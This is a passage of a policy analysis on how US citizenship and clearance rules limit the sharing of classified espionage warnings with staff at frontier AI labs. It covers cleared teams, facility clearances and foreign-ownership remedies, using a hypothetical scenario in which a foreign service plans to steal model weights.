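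Officials would also deny clearances to some employees who are willing to apply. Refusals are uncommon overall, but they may be more common at an AI lab, which probably has more staff with parents in China than a shipyard does. The table uses a 90 percent approval rate, which is also an invented figure. The last row is based on the assumption that an agency would sponsor 30 people.

The 35 percent column is included in case Hammond's figure is too high. That number comes from treating CSET's 70 percent as if it were the lab's foreign-born share and assuming that half of those people have naturalised, as in the country as a whole.

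| | 35% foreign nationals | 50% (Hammond's low end) | 65% (Hammond's high end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals, excluded by the rule | 350 | 500 | 650 |
| US citizens | 650 | 500 | 350 |
| Citizens willing to apply (assumed 80%) | 520 | 400 | 280 |
| Of those, likely to succeed (assumed 90%) | 468 | 360 | 252 |
| Sponsored (assumed 30 places) | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Hammond's range implies that between a quarter and a little over a third of the research staff could hold a clearance if someone sponsored them all. If officials refused 30 percent of applicants instead of 10, as they might at a lab where many of the citizens are recent immigrants from China, the right-hand column would end with 196 people who could be cleared, about one in five.

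In practice, the limit on how many clearances a contractor may request would restrict access much more than any of this. A lab with 30 places would have 30 cleared researchers whether a third or two thirds of its staff were foreign. A lab on bad terms with Washington may get even fewer places. Anthropic's filing, as EconoTimes describes it, lists unfavourable treatment over security clearances among the possible consequences of its political positions.

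The foreign share does affect who those 30 can be. If one engineer understands the password software, the chance that she is a foreign national is 50 to 65 percent. If three engineers understand it, the chance that all three are foreign nationals is between about 13 percent (0.5³) and 27 percent (0.65³). This calculation assumes that citizenship is randomly distributed across teams. Where engineers recruit their old classmates, whole teams may share a nationality, which makes it more likely that no citizen knows the system.

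### From a visa to a clearance

Some of the 500 to 650 foreign nationals will become citizens, and most people in their position seem to want to stay. CSET cites a finding that about 74 percent of foreign-born graduates of top American AI doctoral programmes planned to apply for permanent residency or citizenship when eligible. The obstacle is the long time it takes to become a citizen.

For most skilled workers, the route to a green card begins with the employer. The company has to show the Labor Department that it could not find a qualified American for the job, a process called labour certification, and then petition the immigration service. Rahman reports that the Trump administration has suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the certification programme. Researchers with strong enough records can skip certification if they qualify for the first category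 of employment green cards, which covers people of "extraordinary ability" and outstanding researchers, or if they show that their work is in the national interest.

After that comes the queue. US law provides about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for spouses and children, and generally allows people from any one country no more than 7 percent of the total. India and China have far more applicants than that. A person's country, for this purpose, is normally the country of *birth*. An engineer who was born in Bangalore and later became Canadian waits with the Indians, although the export rules would treat her as Canadian. (If her husband was born in France, she can usually wait in the French line instead.)

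In October 2025 the State Department was issuing second-category green cards, which go mainly to people with advanced degrees, to Indians who had joined the queue in spring 2013. For people born in China the date was spring 2021. Waits in the first category were much shorter, with dates in 2022 for both countries. Those dates reflect only the waits of people who had reached the front, and an Indian who joins the second-category queue today may wait much longer than twelve years.

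The employee must then wait five years to apply for citizenship (three if married to and living with an American), and the application takes some months. The clearance process can start only after citizenship is granted. In late 2024, DCSA took an average of roughly eight months to process Top Secret cases and four to five months to process Secret ones. Those averages exclude the slowest tenth of cases, which are likely to include those of immigrants with family abroad. The figures are also two years old, and the agency has been trying to reduce its backlog since then.

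A Chinese-born researcher in the second category would need around eleven years from joining the queue to holding a Top Secret clearance, and an Indian-born researcher around nineteen, if they waited as long as the people who reached the front in 2025. With a first-category petition, either might need nine or ten years. These totals exclude any years spent studying, or working on a visa before the employer started the paperwork.

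A contested case takes even longer. The applicant who grew up in Taiwan was still receiving rulings about four years after he applied, and the mechanical engineer whose parents live in China lost his case two decades after he arrived as a student.

The engineer from Bangalore is better placed than most because her green card is due next spring and the slowest part of the process is behind her. She could apply for citizenship in 2032 and might hold a Top Secret clearance in 2033, which is too late to help against a foreign service that plans to steal the weights this month. The foreign share of the lab's staff will not fall much through naturalisation while the lab keeps hiring people at the start of the same queue.

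### Research staff and security staff

Hammond's range applies only to research teams. Employees who defend the network, investigate intrusions and look for insider threats are the most likely to receive a threat briefing, and they may be citizens more often than the researchers are.

Security engineers who trained at the National Security Agency, in a military cyber unit or on classified work for a defence contractor were almost always US citizens at the time, because the job required it. A lab that hires from those places gets citizens without having to require citizenship, and sometimes gets people with an old clearance that is easier to revive than a new one is to obtain. But many security engineers trained at technology companies, which hire from all over the world.

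No lab is known to have published the citizenship of its security team, and none of the studies of AI talent covers security staff, because few of them write conference papers. The GPT-5 list, which mixes researchers with marketing and design staff, had a much lower share of Chinese degrees than the conference did. That is consistent with foreign shares being lower outside research, but the list doesn't separate out security staff, and the comparison is of degrees rather than citizenship.

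Infrastructure engineers, who build the storage, the networks and the systems that issue passwords, fall between the two groups. The engineer from Bangalore is one of them. These engineers may write few papers and have no security job title, and there does not appear to be even a rough estimate of how many are foreign nationals.

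## What a lab loses when only some staff can be briefed

Suppose an agency learns that a foreign intelligence service has taken over the remote-maintenance accounts of a small contractor that looks after the network equipment in a lab's training cluster. The service plans to copy the model's weights when the current training run ends. The agency briefs the lab's head of security, an American who used to work at the National Security Agency and has a clearance.

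Clinton's order requires the recipient of a warning like this to be eligible for access and to have a need to know, and the agency must confirm both before sharing any of it. To use the warning, the recipient also needs the technical knowledge to work out what it means for this cluster and the authority to act on it. The head of security easily meets the legal requirements, but she has never configured the cluster's network and cannot stop a training run on her own.

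A lab would lose very little if one person had all four. It loses more when they are split among different people, because the person who knows the classified intelligence is not allowed to explain it to the people who understand the lab's systems.

### One warning inside a lab

The head of security needs help from four colleagues:

| Colleague | What the lab needs from them | Could the agency brief them? |
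|---|---|---|
| Network engineer, a Canadian on a work visa | Working out which machines the contractor can reach | No |
| The engineer from Bangalore | Cancelling the contractor's passwords, which her software issues | No |
| Investigator, an American with no clearance | Searching the logs for signs of copying | Not yet, but he is clearable |
| Vice-president, a German with a green card | Pausing the training run | No |

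She may not tell any of them that a foreign service controls the contractor, which service it is or how the agency found out. The information is classified however she phrases it. Obama's order provides for sanctions against people who fail to protect classified information, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2022) describes criminal, civil and administrative penalties for disclosing such information.

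A briefed employee can still give ordinary instructions, because the lab's own network, logs and contracts aren't classified. But she has to avoid instructions that reveal the classified information. If she asks an unbriefed foreign engineer to cancel one contractor's passwords tonight, the engineer will guess why. A careful employee would first agree the wording with the agency that briefed her.

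The head of security can easily disguise the password change by ordering new passwords for every outside company, including the contractor in question, with some inconvenience to the lab. The network engineer's job is harder to disguise. She can ask him to list what each outside company can reach, but he won't know which one to start with and may spend a week on the wrong one, such as the company that services the lifts.

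The investigator has a similar problem. If the source reported that the service disguises its copying as software updates, he could use that detail to search for exactly the right thing, but it may also be what the agency most wants to protect. He could hear it if he had a clearance, but that would probably come months after the training run had ended.

The vice-president may be the hardest to persuade. Pausing the run would delay a new model, and he would have to accept the delay because of a danger his colleague cannot describe. He might trust her the first time, but perhaps not after two or three alarms that, as far as he could tell, came to nothing. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (2021), a group of executives who advise the president on infrastructure, had this difficulty in mind when it proposed a joint centre for companies and intelligence agencies. It wanted companies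 to send staff who could take recommendations back to their own leaders "with credibility".

The agency can also lose its source if the lab acts on the warning. *Using Classified Intelligence to Defend Unclassified Networks* describes this dilemma. If the lab shuts out the contractor an hour after the briefing, the foreign service may work out that someone talked. The agency may therefore ask the lab to wait, or to hide the change in a routine upgrade, and the people who carry out the upgrade won't know why the timing matters.

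The agency can avoid much of this problem by approving one unclassified sentence, such as "Replace the remote accounts of this contractor." The National Infrastructure Advisory Council recommended something similar, in which company experts help analysts identify the minimum information that firms need to act. The sentence would be enough for the engineer from Bangalore and possibly for the vice-president. It would help the network engineer a lot and the investigator less.

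### The chance that everyone can be told

Suppose a fix requires *k* particular people to know the secret, and each could be cleared with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the agency could eventually brief all of them is *pᵏ*. For four people, each with a 50 percent chance of being clearable, that is about 6 percent.

| Chance that each person is clearable (*p*) | One person | Two people | Four people |
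|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 0.36 | 36% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 41% |

The top two rows roughly match the hypothetical research staff of 1,000, if Hammond's estimate of the foreign share is right. The bottom row might describe a company with few foreign staff, but even there the agency could brief all four people less than half the time.

One objection is that labs don't staff their security work at random. They know that some jobs will involve classified information and can give those jobs to citizens. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. If a lab fills all four jobs with former intelligence officers, *p* is close to 1 and the lab learns nothing from the calculation.

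A lab can also keep more than one person who understands each system. Suppose two people can do each of the four jobs, and each of them is clearable with probability 0.5. The chance that at least one of the two is clearable is 75 percent, and the chance that this holds for all four jobs is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent, compared with 6 percent when only one person can do each job. With three people for each job it rises to about 59 percent, though few labs will want to train three people on every piece of software as a precaution against espionage.

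The better objection is that *k* should count only the people who have to know the secret. Four people had to act on the warning about the contractor, but they didn't all have to know who stole the passwords. The engineer from Bangalore, for example, can cancel them without knowing that. If only the head of security has to know, *k* is 1, and the lab already employs the one person it needs to have briefed.

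This is probably right for most warnings. It fails when the secret is itself technical, like the flaw in the password software, because then the person who fixes the system has to know what is wrong with it. A lab can choose its head of security with clearances in mind, but it can't choose who wrote a piece of software three years ago. So the calculation exaggerates the everyday problem, and it is a fair guide to the rarer case in which a warning turns on details that only a few specialists understand. (Small cleared teams are the usual remedy, and they work best where the specialists happen to be citizens.)

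### What electricity, banking and telecoms companies found

Other industries have had this problem for longer, although citizenship was not the main cause. Most people at an American power company could probably qualify for a clearance, but few had one. According to a report quoted in Nextgov's *Critical Read* (2012), defence contractors have many cleared employees, while electricity companies often have "few, if any".

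The National Infrastructure Advisory Council interviewed 38 experts for a study of how the government could help protect essential networks from cyber attack. It concluded in 2017 that too few of the right people in private companies had the clearances they needed to receive warnings in time and act on them. Clearances could take more than a year, and people who changed jobs often had to start again because agencies didn't readily accept each other's decisions.

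Even cleared staff could have trouble receiving a warning, because some had to travel for more than an hour to a room approved for classified discussions, or fly to Washington. The council wanted every organisation that ran the most critical systems to have at least two people with Top Secret clearances and access to compartmented intelligence, all within an hour of a secure room. Because two was a minimum, the low number is only weak evidence that a company can manage with very few briefed staff.

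The 2017 study also found that businesses that could have acted at once were often among the last to know. This was partly because the Department of Homeland Security, which was responsible for warning companies, often didn't own the intelligence and had to ask another agency to declassify it. Much like the lab's head of security, the department had a warning it wasn't allowed to pass on.

By January 2021 the council had decided that briefings were not enough, because government threat data often lacked the context to show what an attack would do to a particular company's systems. Its proposed centre would put cleared company analysts next to intelligence analysts around the clock and connect the company analysts to their own firms' networks, so that the person who could read a threat report could also check the firm's systems. This is the most direct way to deal with the problem that those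 eligible for clearance may not be those with the technical knowledge, but it only works if the people who know the systems can get clearances.

The most systematic evidence is in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO asked 14 agencies and seven outside bodies what hindered the sharing of information about cyber threats. Thirteen of the 21 cited limits on sharing classified or sensitive information. Ten cited late warnings, and nine cited warnings that companies could not act on. All 14 agencies acknowledged that at least some of these problems remained.

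Some of the examples resemble a lab's situation. Transportation Department officials told GAO that only companies with cleared staff could join certain classified briefings. Transportation Security Administration officials had read intelligence reports about attacks on American transport companies, but the reports concealed the companies' names. The officials struggled to get the names, so they couldn't warn the companies. One industry council reported that companies with an international presence could not always get information that an agency had restricted, even when it was unclassified. A frontier lab with offices abroad and several hundred foreign employees could easily face the same obstacle.

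GAO counted organisations with complaints, not attacks that a better briefing would have stopped, so its figures don't measure the size of the loss. They do show that a mostly citizen workforce doesn't solve the problem. If the United States dropped its citizenship rule, labs would still face slow investigations, too few sponsored places and agencies reluctant to share.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) now offers monthly Secret-level briefings to cleared staff of infrastructure companies. They can attend by secure video from centres around the country, which avoids much of the travel that briefings used to require. The briefings add classified context to public alerts, which helps a company decide what to fix first. But a Secret briefing for a whole industry is unlikely to include a tip from a human source about one lab's contractor.

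By 2023, according to GAO, the Energy Department was running a more ambitious scheme for the energy industry, a pilot centre where government and company analysts studied threats together. The Pentagon has a classified network that sends contractors intelligence about threats to their companies. A Council on Foreign Relations article warned that a similar network for other industries would require massively expanding the number of people with access to classified information, when some five million Americans already had clearances.

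AI labs are at an earlier stage. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center is responsible for the partnerships that Trump ordered in June 2026, which could include mock attacks and work on data-centre security. But Defense One noted in July that the White House had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI, though it had for quantum computing. Lab representatives already take part in some classified meetings. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, OpenAI and Anthropic each held a classified briefing with congressional staff in April 2026. The labs gave these briefings, and the article does not cover who attended or what they could tell colleagues afterwards.

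### Warnings to staff who are themselves targets

Some threats target a lab's employees rather than its computer systems. Suppose a source has seen a foreign intelligence service's list of lab employees whose parents live in one Chinese province, with a note of which parents depend on a state pension. The employees on that list most need the warning. But the citizenship rule excludes those who have not naturalised, and officials may deny the rest clearance because their parents live in China.

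The agency has reason to be cautious, because someone on the list may already be cooperating with the service, willingly or not, and a detailed warning would then reach the service too. The agency usually can't tell which employee that is. But if it warns nobody, the loyal majority will be unprepared when the service approaches them, and easier to frighten into helping.

Foreign staff can still get general advice. ODNI publishes unclassified guidance for technology companies, written with the other Five Eyes countries, on insiders, suppliers and foreign travel. It warns that hostile services can operate more easily abroad than in the United States, and that some governments can legally compel people to help their intelligence services, as China can under its National Intelligence Law. An engineer visiting her parents abroad could learn from this to leave her work laptop at home and be wary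 of a stranger who asks about her job.

The same guidance recommends extra training and support for people in high-risk roles. It also advises companies to make reporting concerns easy and routine, and to handle reports without blame. This matters a great deal to someone under pressure, such as a researcher whose brother in Shanghai the police have just visited. She may wonder whether mentioning it will lose her access to her project, or her job and with it her visa.

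The FBI also gives unclassified briefings. Officials from one industry council told GAO that the bureau regularly briefs companies in their industry on cyber threats. These briefings don't require a clearance, so a lab could send its foreign staff to similar ones. But the information can arrive late. Officials from another council complained that the FBI waited until March 2022 to share information about attacks on election officials in October 2021.

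An employee would not learn from any of this that a foreign intelligence service has targeted her in particular. An FBI agent could warn her in person, without showing her anything classified, if the agency that owns the intelligence agreed to the wording. A warning such as "Be careful who contacts you on this trip" might be enough and would reveal little about the source. How often agents give such warnings to lab staff is not public.

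Foreign employees can also give information to the lab or the FBI, and they need neither citizenship nor a clearance to do so. An employee who reports that a man from the consulate has invited her to lunch may know about the approach before any American agency does. A lab that wants early warning of pressure on its staff may therefore get more from earning the trust of its foreign employees than from briefing another American executive.

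### Defences that need no secret

Most of what protects a lab is public knowledge. The same was true for the telecoms companies targeted by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had probably reached as many as 80 telephone and internet providers by late 2024. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) quotes an official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, who had seen no methods that looked new or highly sophisticated. Many of the break-ins exploited known weaknesses in the companies' equipment. The government's advice, as Fortune (2024) summarised it, was to encrypt data, centralise systems and monitor them consistently, and it was public, so engineers of any nationality could read it.

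The National Infrastructure Advisory Council had made a similar complaint in 2017, when it found that many companies neglected basic security even though good tools were available. Labs can also introduce basic controls against insider threats without classified briefings. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI, researchers said AI companies needed tighter controls on what employees can access.

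Some evidence points the other way. The FBI said in December 2024 that the telecoms companies that had worked with the government longest were furthest along in removing the hackers. The government's information may have helped them, or companies with good security teams may call the FBI sooner. Jamil Jaffer, who runs the National Security Institute at George Mason University, put more weight on intelligence. He told CyberScoop that the government had failed to share what it knew about Salt Typhoon with the industry: "we had that information and didn’t know what to do with it".

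Intelligence is most useful for deciding what to do first. In its 2021 proposal, the council noted that a federal database was adding nearly 50 software flaws a day, and that fixing one could take a team months. No company can treat them all as urgent, so even a lab with excellent engineers would benefit from a tip that a foreign service is using a particular flaw this month.

In the contractor case, though, the lab could have put most of the defenses in place before the warning. It could have given the maintenance accounts no route to the weights, made their passwords expire after each visit and required two employees to approve any large transfer out of the cluster. The engineer from Bangalore could have built all of that. The lab would still want the agency's warning to know which contractor to investigate first, but it would lose much less if only one person could hear it.

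## Small cleared teams in a mostly uncleared company

In the contractor case, only one employee at the lab could hear the warning, but four others had to act on it. A lab can narrow that gap with a cleared team, a few citizens who hold clearances in a company where almost nobody else does. They usually come from security and senior management. An agency briefs the team, which then decides what the lab should change and gives uncleared colleagues instructions they can follow without knowing the reason.

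Suppose the lab's American chief executive and two American network engineers had clearances, in addition to the head of security. One of the engineers could trace which machines the contractor can reach, a job the head of security found hard to disguise. The chief executive could tell the German vice-president to pause the training run.

### How a company gets a facility clearance

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government must normally approve a company before any of its staff may see classified information for a contract, so a lab can't simply choose a few citizens and send them to a briefing. This approval, called a facility clearance, is a decision about the business and not just a building.

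A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. An agency with classified work to award, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor it. A lab that only wants to protect itself may still qualify, because the government broadly defines the agreement required for sponsorship. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018), a directive from the office at the National Archives that oversees the system, counts memoranda of understanding, government programmes and ordinary contracts. So an agency could probably sign an agreement to share intelligence with a lab about the theft of model weights, and sponsor the lab on that basis. No agency is publicly known to have done this.

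The agency that supervises the company's security, usually DCSA, then examines the company. It must be organised under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. It also has to fill three posts:

- **The senior management official** is the person in charge of the company.
- **The facility security officer** runs the protection of classified information from day to day.
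- **The insider threat official** runs a programme to spot employees who might leak or steal.

All three must normally be US citizens with clearances at the same level as the company's. One person may hold more than one post, so the company needs very few people to fill them.

The senior management official must also make decisions "based on classified threat reporting". That gives warnings to someone who can order a halt to a training run, which is what the lab needed in the contractor case. But the regulation ties this duty to the damage from losing *classified* information, and a lab's ordinary weights are not classified. A chief executive might therefore be warned about threats to the Pentagon documents in the company's safe but not about a plan to copy its best model.

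A facility clearance lets a company's staff see classified information, but the company needs a further approval to store it in a safe on its premises. A lab that only wants warnings could do without storage and send its team to read them in a government room.

### Foreign founders, directors and investors

A company may need more than three cleared officials. It must also list anyone else who has a majority stake or enough authority to influence how it is run. The supervising agency can require these people to get clearances too or let the board formally exclude them.

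To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution that names the person and declares that they will have no access to classified information. It must also declare that the person's position would not let them adversely affect the company's classified work. The board could easily make the first declaration about a French co-founder with a green card who is the lab's chief scientist. The second would be harder, because she decides which projects get engineers and computing time, and the cleared staff may depend on her for both. The agency might want the board to put classified work under someone else first.

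If she were the chief executive, the company could not normally exclude her. The regulation lets a company exclude its top manager temporarily while the manager's clearance is pending, but a foreign national has no clearance to wait for. A company can also get a limited facility clearance for a single narrow contract. If the clearance is limited because of foreign influence, managers other than the security officer may be citizens of the country the influence comes from, provided that country's government vouches for them. Regular threat briefings would hardly fit that exception.

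A lab with a foreign chief executive could instead set up a subsidiary run by an American. When a subsidiary does all the classified work, the Information Security Oversight Office allows the supervising agency to exclude the parent company rather than clear it. This can work well for selling software to the government. (Google sells to agencies through a subsidiary, Google Public Sector, though whether its parent is excluded is not public.) But it works poorly for receiving warnings, because a subsidiary president who learned that a foreign intelligence service was about to steal from the parent would have no authority over the parent's computers and could not warn the people who control them.

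The government separately reviews investors for what it calls foreign ownership, control or influence. A "foreign interest" can be a foreign government, a foreign company or any individual who is not a US citizen or national, so the French co-founder counts even with her green card. The government looks at whether such an interest has the power, used or not, to decide company matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work.

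An ordinary engineer doesn't have that kind of power. A lab could employ 650 foreign researchers without being under foreign influence in this sense, but a single large loan from a foreign bank might raise the issue.

The company answers a questionnaire about its foreign ties. Officials consider the size of any foreign stake, whether a foreign government is behind it, whether there is a record of espionage against American targets, and what security agreements the United States has with the country. If they find a problem with ownership, the remedy depends on how much power the investor has:

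| Investor's position | Usual remedy | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Shares but no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board identifies the investor and certifies every year that it has no access to classified information |
| A board seat but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared American outsider joins the board |
| Effective control | Special security agreement | The investor keeps a minority voice on the board; access to Top Secret or compartmented information normally needs a finding that it is consistent with national security |
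| Effective control, but the investor gives up its votes | Voting trust or proxy agreement | Cleared Americans vote the shares, and the company faces no extra limits on access |

A sovereign wealth fund with 3 percent of a lab and no board seat would probably need only the first of these. A fund that could appoint directors would be harder to accommodate. Companies also have to report material changes in their foreign ties, which could mean a lot of paperwork for a lab that keeps raising money abroad.

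In April 2026, when Anthropic was still privately held, its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) named Google and Amazon Web Services, both American, as the only publicly held companies with 10 percent or more of its stock. Court rules don't require such disclosures to list smaller stakes or private funds, so the brief doesn't show whether Anthropic had to adopt any of these remedies.

### Two lighter routes

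The Department of Homeland Security runs a programme that shares classified information about cyber threats with selected employees of companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. The programme also takes over most of the duties of a company's security officer. An executive signs a security agreement with the department, and the company names a cleared employee as its contact.

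The programme was designed to warn companies, but it is open only to those that have no facility clearance, no other agreement requiring classified access and no need to store classified documents. A lab that already does classified work for the Pentagon therefore cannot join and has to get its warnings through its existing clearance. A lab with no such work could join if the department accepted it as critical infrastructure. The government's 2013 list of infrastructure sectors includes information technology but has no entry for AI, so a lab would have to argue that it belongs to the information technology sector.

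A company under foreign influence may join if Homeland Security proposes safeguards that satisfy the other supervising agencies. If those agencies object, the department can take the dispute to the president's national security adviser. The information must also be releasable to the foreign country involved. The citizenship rule still applies to the employees who attend.

A one-time read-in is simpler. An agency tells one executive one piece of classified information, usually in a government room, after the executive signs a nondisclosure agreement. The company needs no facility clearance because the agency gives access directly to the executive. The executive still has to satisfy Clinton's order but may get temporary eligibility.

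A read-in suits a warning that requires one large decision, such as delaying the release of a model. It would help less in the contractor case, because the chief executive would know which company to worry about but could not tell an uncleared head of security why. The agency would also have to arrange another meeting if it learned more the following week. Agencies do not disclose how often they read in executives at AI labs.

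### Anthropic's cleared staff

The best-documented case of a cleared group inside a frontier lab is Anthropic's. DCSA vetted the company for 18 months and then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which the court listed among the undisputed facts in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A lab that found a sponsor today would wait until mid-2028 if its vetting took as long.

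Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said under oath that employees with security clearances had adapted the company's Claude Sonnet model for classified use. Anthropic later built a separate version, Claude Gov, for national security agencies. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), called Anthropic the first frontier AI company to deploy models on the government's classified networks.

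Some of its engineers have also worked inside the National Security Agency. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that about half a dozen were there, helping the agency use and customise Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the story, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers were assisting with active operations. Later that month, parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to the headline of DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). It is unclear how this affected the engineers.

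A company can employ many foreign nationals and still do classified work. Anthropic has had H-1B workers since at least 2021, and DCSA still cleared it. The government later complained about Anthropic's foreign workforce in a filing made during a contract dispute. In the same filing, the Pentagon said that other AI companies also employed foreigners but that assurances from their leaders reduced the risk.

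They are much weaker evidence that warnings reach the people who need them, because nearly all the documented information went from the company to the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that once Anthropic supplies a model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, the company can neither see what users type nor alter the model. The cleared staff can do this job well while bringing almost nothing classified back to the office. Anthropic also gave information to the government when it briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing Mythos outside the company.

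Samuel Hammond, who estimated how many of the labs' staff are foreign nationals, has credited Anthropic for working with the National Security Agency to share intelligence. He did not specify what was shared, who shared it, or who received it.

The engineers at the agency come closest to what a cleared team needs. They presumably have clearances, and they know the company's technology far better than most executives do. But their need to know covers only the agency's project. If one of them came across a report about a plot against Anthropic, she could not tell the company's head of security without the agency's approval. If the agency decided to warn the company, though, she would be a good person to brief.

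Less is public about the other labs. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and given Congress a classified briefing, so it very likely has some cleared staff, but there appears to be no comparable public account of its facility clearance, or of Google's or xAI's. One reason may be that the Code of Federal Regulations forbids companies to use their facility clearances for advertising or promotion. Companies can still advertise jobs that require a personal clearance, and those advertisements are often the best clue outsiders have.

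### Choosing the members

A lab that only wants to satisfy the regulation will clear its chief executive, its security officer and perhaps a lawyer. They could receive a warning about the contractor and authorise almost any response, but they might not understand the warning well enough to choose one.

The number of engineers the lab should add depends on how many systems it has to protect. Suppose a theft could involve any of 20 systems, such as the training cluster's storage, password software and network, and a good engineer knows three of them well. Seven cleared engineers could cover all 20 if their knowledge overlapped little. The lab would need 14 to have two people for every system, so that a holiday or a resignation leaves no gap. With a few managers and security staff, the team would come to about 20 people. That is well under the 30 places assumed for the research staff of 1,000,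 although the lab would have to persuade its sponsor that the agreement required that many.

The arithmetic depends on citizens being available for all 20 systems. Where only foreign nationals know a system, the lab can ask an American who could get a clearance to learn it from them. The engineer from Bangalore could spend a few weeks teaching a colleague the password software. The colleague wouldn't become as good at it as she is, but he would know where to look if a warning came. Having a second person who understood the code would be useful to the lab even if no warning ever came.

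Few people have both seniority and technical knowledge, so most teams will need some members with each. Senior people can get an order obeyed, but they travel a lot and are easier for a foreign intelligence service to watch. In an overnight emergency, a principal engineer who can change the storage system herself may be more useful than a chief executive who is on a flight.

The team also needs authority to act without having to persuade anyone first. If the head of security has to convince the vice-president every time, she will be tempted to hint at the classified information. The lab could agree in advance on a written rule that lets any two cleared members suspend an outside company's access or block large transfers for 72 hours without giving a reason. A longer stop would need the chief executive's approval. The time limit would make the rule easier for research managers to accept.

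To keep its facility clearance, a lab must always have a cleared employee in the posts of security officer and insider threat official. If the lab has only one suitable person, her resignation could put the clearance in doubt. A replacement who already holds a clearance can often start quickly, but an uncleared one may need temporary eligibility first. It is safer to clear a deputy while the first officer is still there.

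Some people may be reluctant to apply because their employer will see the form, but the security officer may review the form only to check that it is complete and may not share its contents within the company.

### Orders without reasons

Engineers tend to dislike changing a system without being told why, and labs hire people who ask questions. Still, the practice has precedents. Companies already ask staff to keep documents for an undisclosed lawsuit or to prepare for a merger under a code name. Software developers regularly fix serious flaws under embargo, describing the change in terms that don't reveal the flaw, before anyone announces it.

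The embargo over Meltdown, a processor flaw disclosed in January 2018, also shows how such secrecy fails. Linux developers had been rushing through a large change that slowed computers down, for reasons that seemed too weak to justify it. Outsiders noticed and guessed that there was a hardware flaw, and the researchers who had found it published about a week earlier than planned. A lab's engineers are at least as good at such guessing.

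A lab can make it harder to guess which unexplained orders follow a classified warning by also giving such orders when there is no warning. If it changes every outside company's passwords on random dates and holds a surprise freeze on transfers twice a year, another freeze is weak evidence that the head of security has just been to a briefing. The drills would take some working time, but a lab might want to run them anyway to find out whether its controls work.

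Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely, and this is harder to deal with. A network engineer who is told only to close a contractor's account will leave open a second account the contractor has through another supplier, which he might have pointed out if he had known the reason. The team can reduce the damage by describing the result it wants, for example that no outside company should be able to reach the training cluster by any route, and letting him work out how to achieve it. It should also put the change through the usual technical review. Reviewers need to see what will change, but they can often catch an error without knowing the reason for the change.

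Unexplained orders are easier to accept if someone independent can check them. The lab could have one cleared director review each order afterwards and tell staff whether it was justified. This would reveal very little about the reason for the order.

### Two classes of staff and a few indispensable people

A cleared team divides colleagues mostly by citizenship. An Indian engineer may know more about the password software than anyone on the team, and may have trained one of its members, but still have to leave the room when the discussion turns to classified material. If team members also get more access to the chief executive and the best projects, foreign staff will conclude that they can advance only so far at the company.

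A lab can prevent most of this by keeping the team's job narrow. Members would receive warnings and issue defensive orders, and no one would need a clearance to lead research or be promoted. The lab can also put uncleared people on its main security committee and have the cleared team bring its instructions there. But the regulation itself limits how far foreign nationals can rise, because a foreign national can't ordinarily be the senior management official of a cleared company.

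The division also creates a security risk, because foreign employees who feel distrusted may be slower to report an odd approach from a consulate.

The company also relies on a handful of people. A foreign intelligence service could identify them from job advertisements or professional profiles, then try to recruit them, threaten them or watch for sudden trips to a government building. A corrupt team member could tell that service what the Americans know. Even without corruption, a team member could misjudge a report, and few colleagues would have the clearance to catch the mistake.

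Each extra team member can catch errors but can also leak classified information. A reasonable compromise may be to send two or three people to each briefing and tell the rest of the team only about the systems they know. The need-to-know rule already requires something close to this. The lab should also avoid filling the team entirely with former intelligence officers. They will be the easiest people to clear, but they may be slow to challenge an agency whose habits they share, and they will often know less about training clusters than the people who built them.

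### The bottleneck in an emergency

A small cleared team works best when warnings arrive one at a time and leave a few days to respond. It could be too slow in a fast attack, when intruders are already copying files. The lab may need 40 engineers at once, and four cleared people would have to turn every new piece of intelligence into an order for them. If each order took 15 minutes to agree on, the four could issue 16 an hour working separately, and fewer if they had to consult each other or the agency.

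The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* examines the related problem of how the US government could bring in outside AI experts during a national security crisis. It found that most of the expertise was outside government, that restricting clearances to citizens would exclude a significant portion of the experts, and that even expedited hiring routinely took three to six months. It recommended a national AI reserve corps whose members the government would vet and clear in advance, train in joint exercises and call up at short notice. Members would have job protections like those of military reservists.

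Such a corps could also help labs, because reservists would need clearances for their government work regardless of their employer's contracts. A lab might end up with a dozen engineers whose clearances it could not otherwise have justified. Before sharing a particular warning with them, the agency would still have to decide that they needed it to help the lab.

The government might call up a lab's reservists on the day the lab needs them most. The Institute for Law & AI expects organisations to resist lending people during a crisis for this reason. If foreign hackers were stealing a lab's weights, its reservists should stay and defend the lab, and the reserve corps's terms of service would need to allow that. A reserve corps also doesn't help foreign staff if membership requires a clearance.

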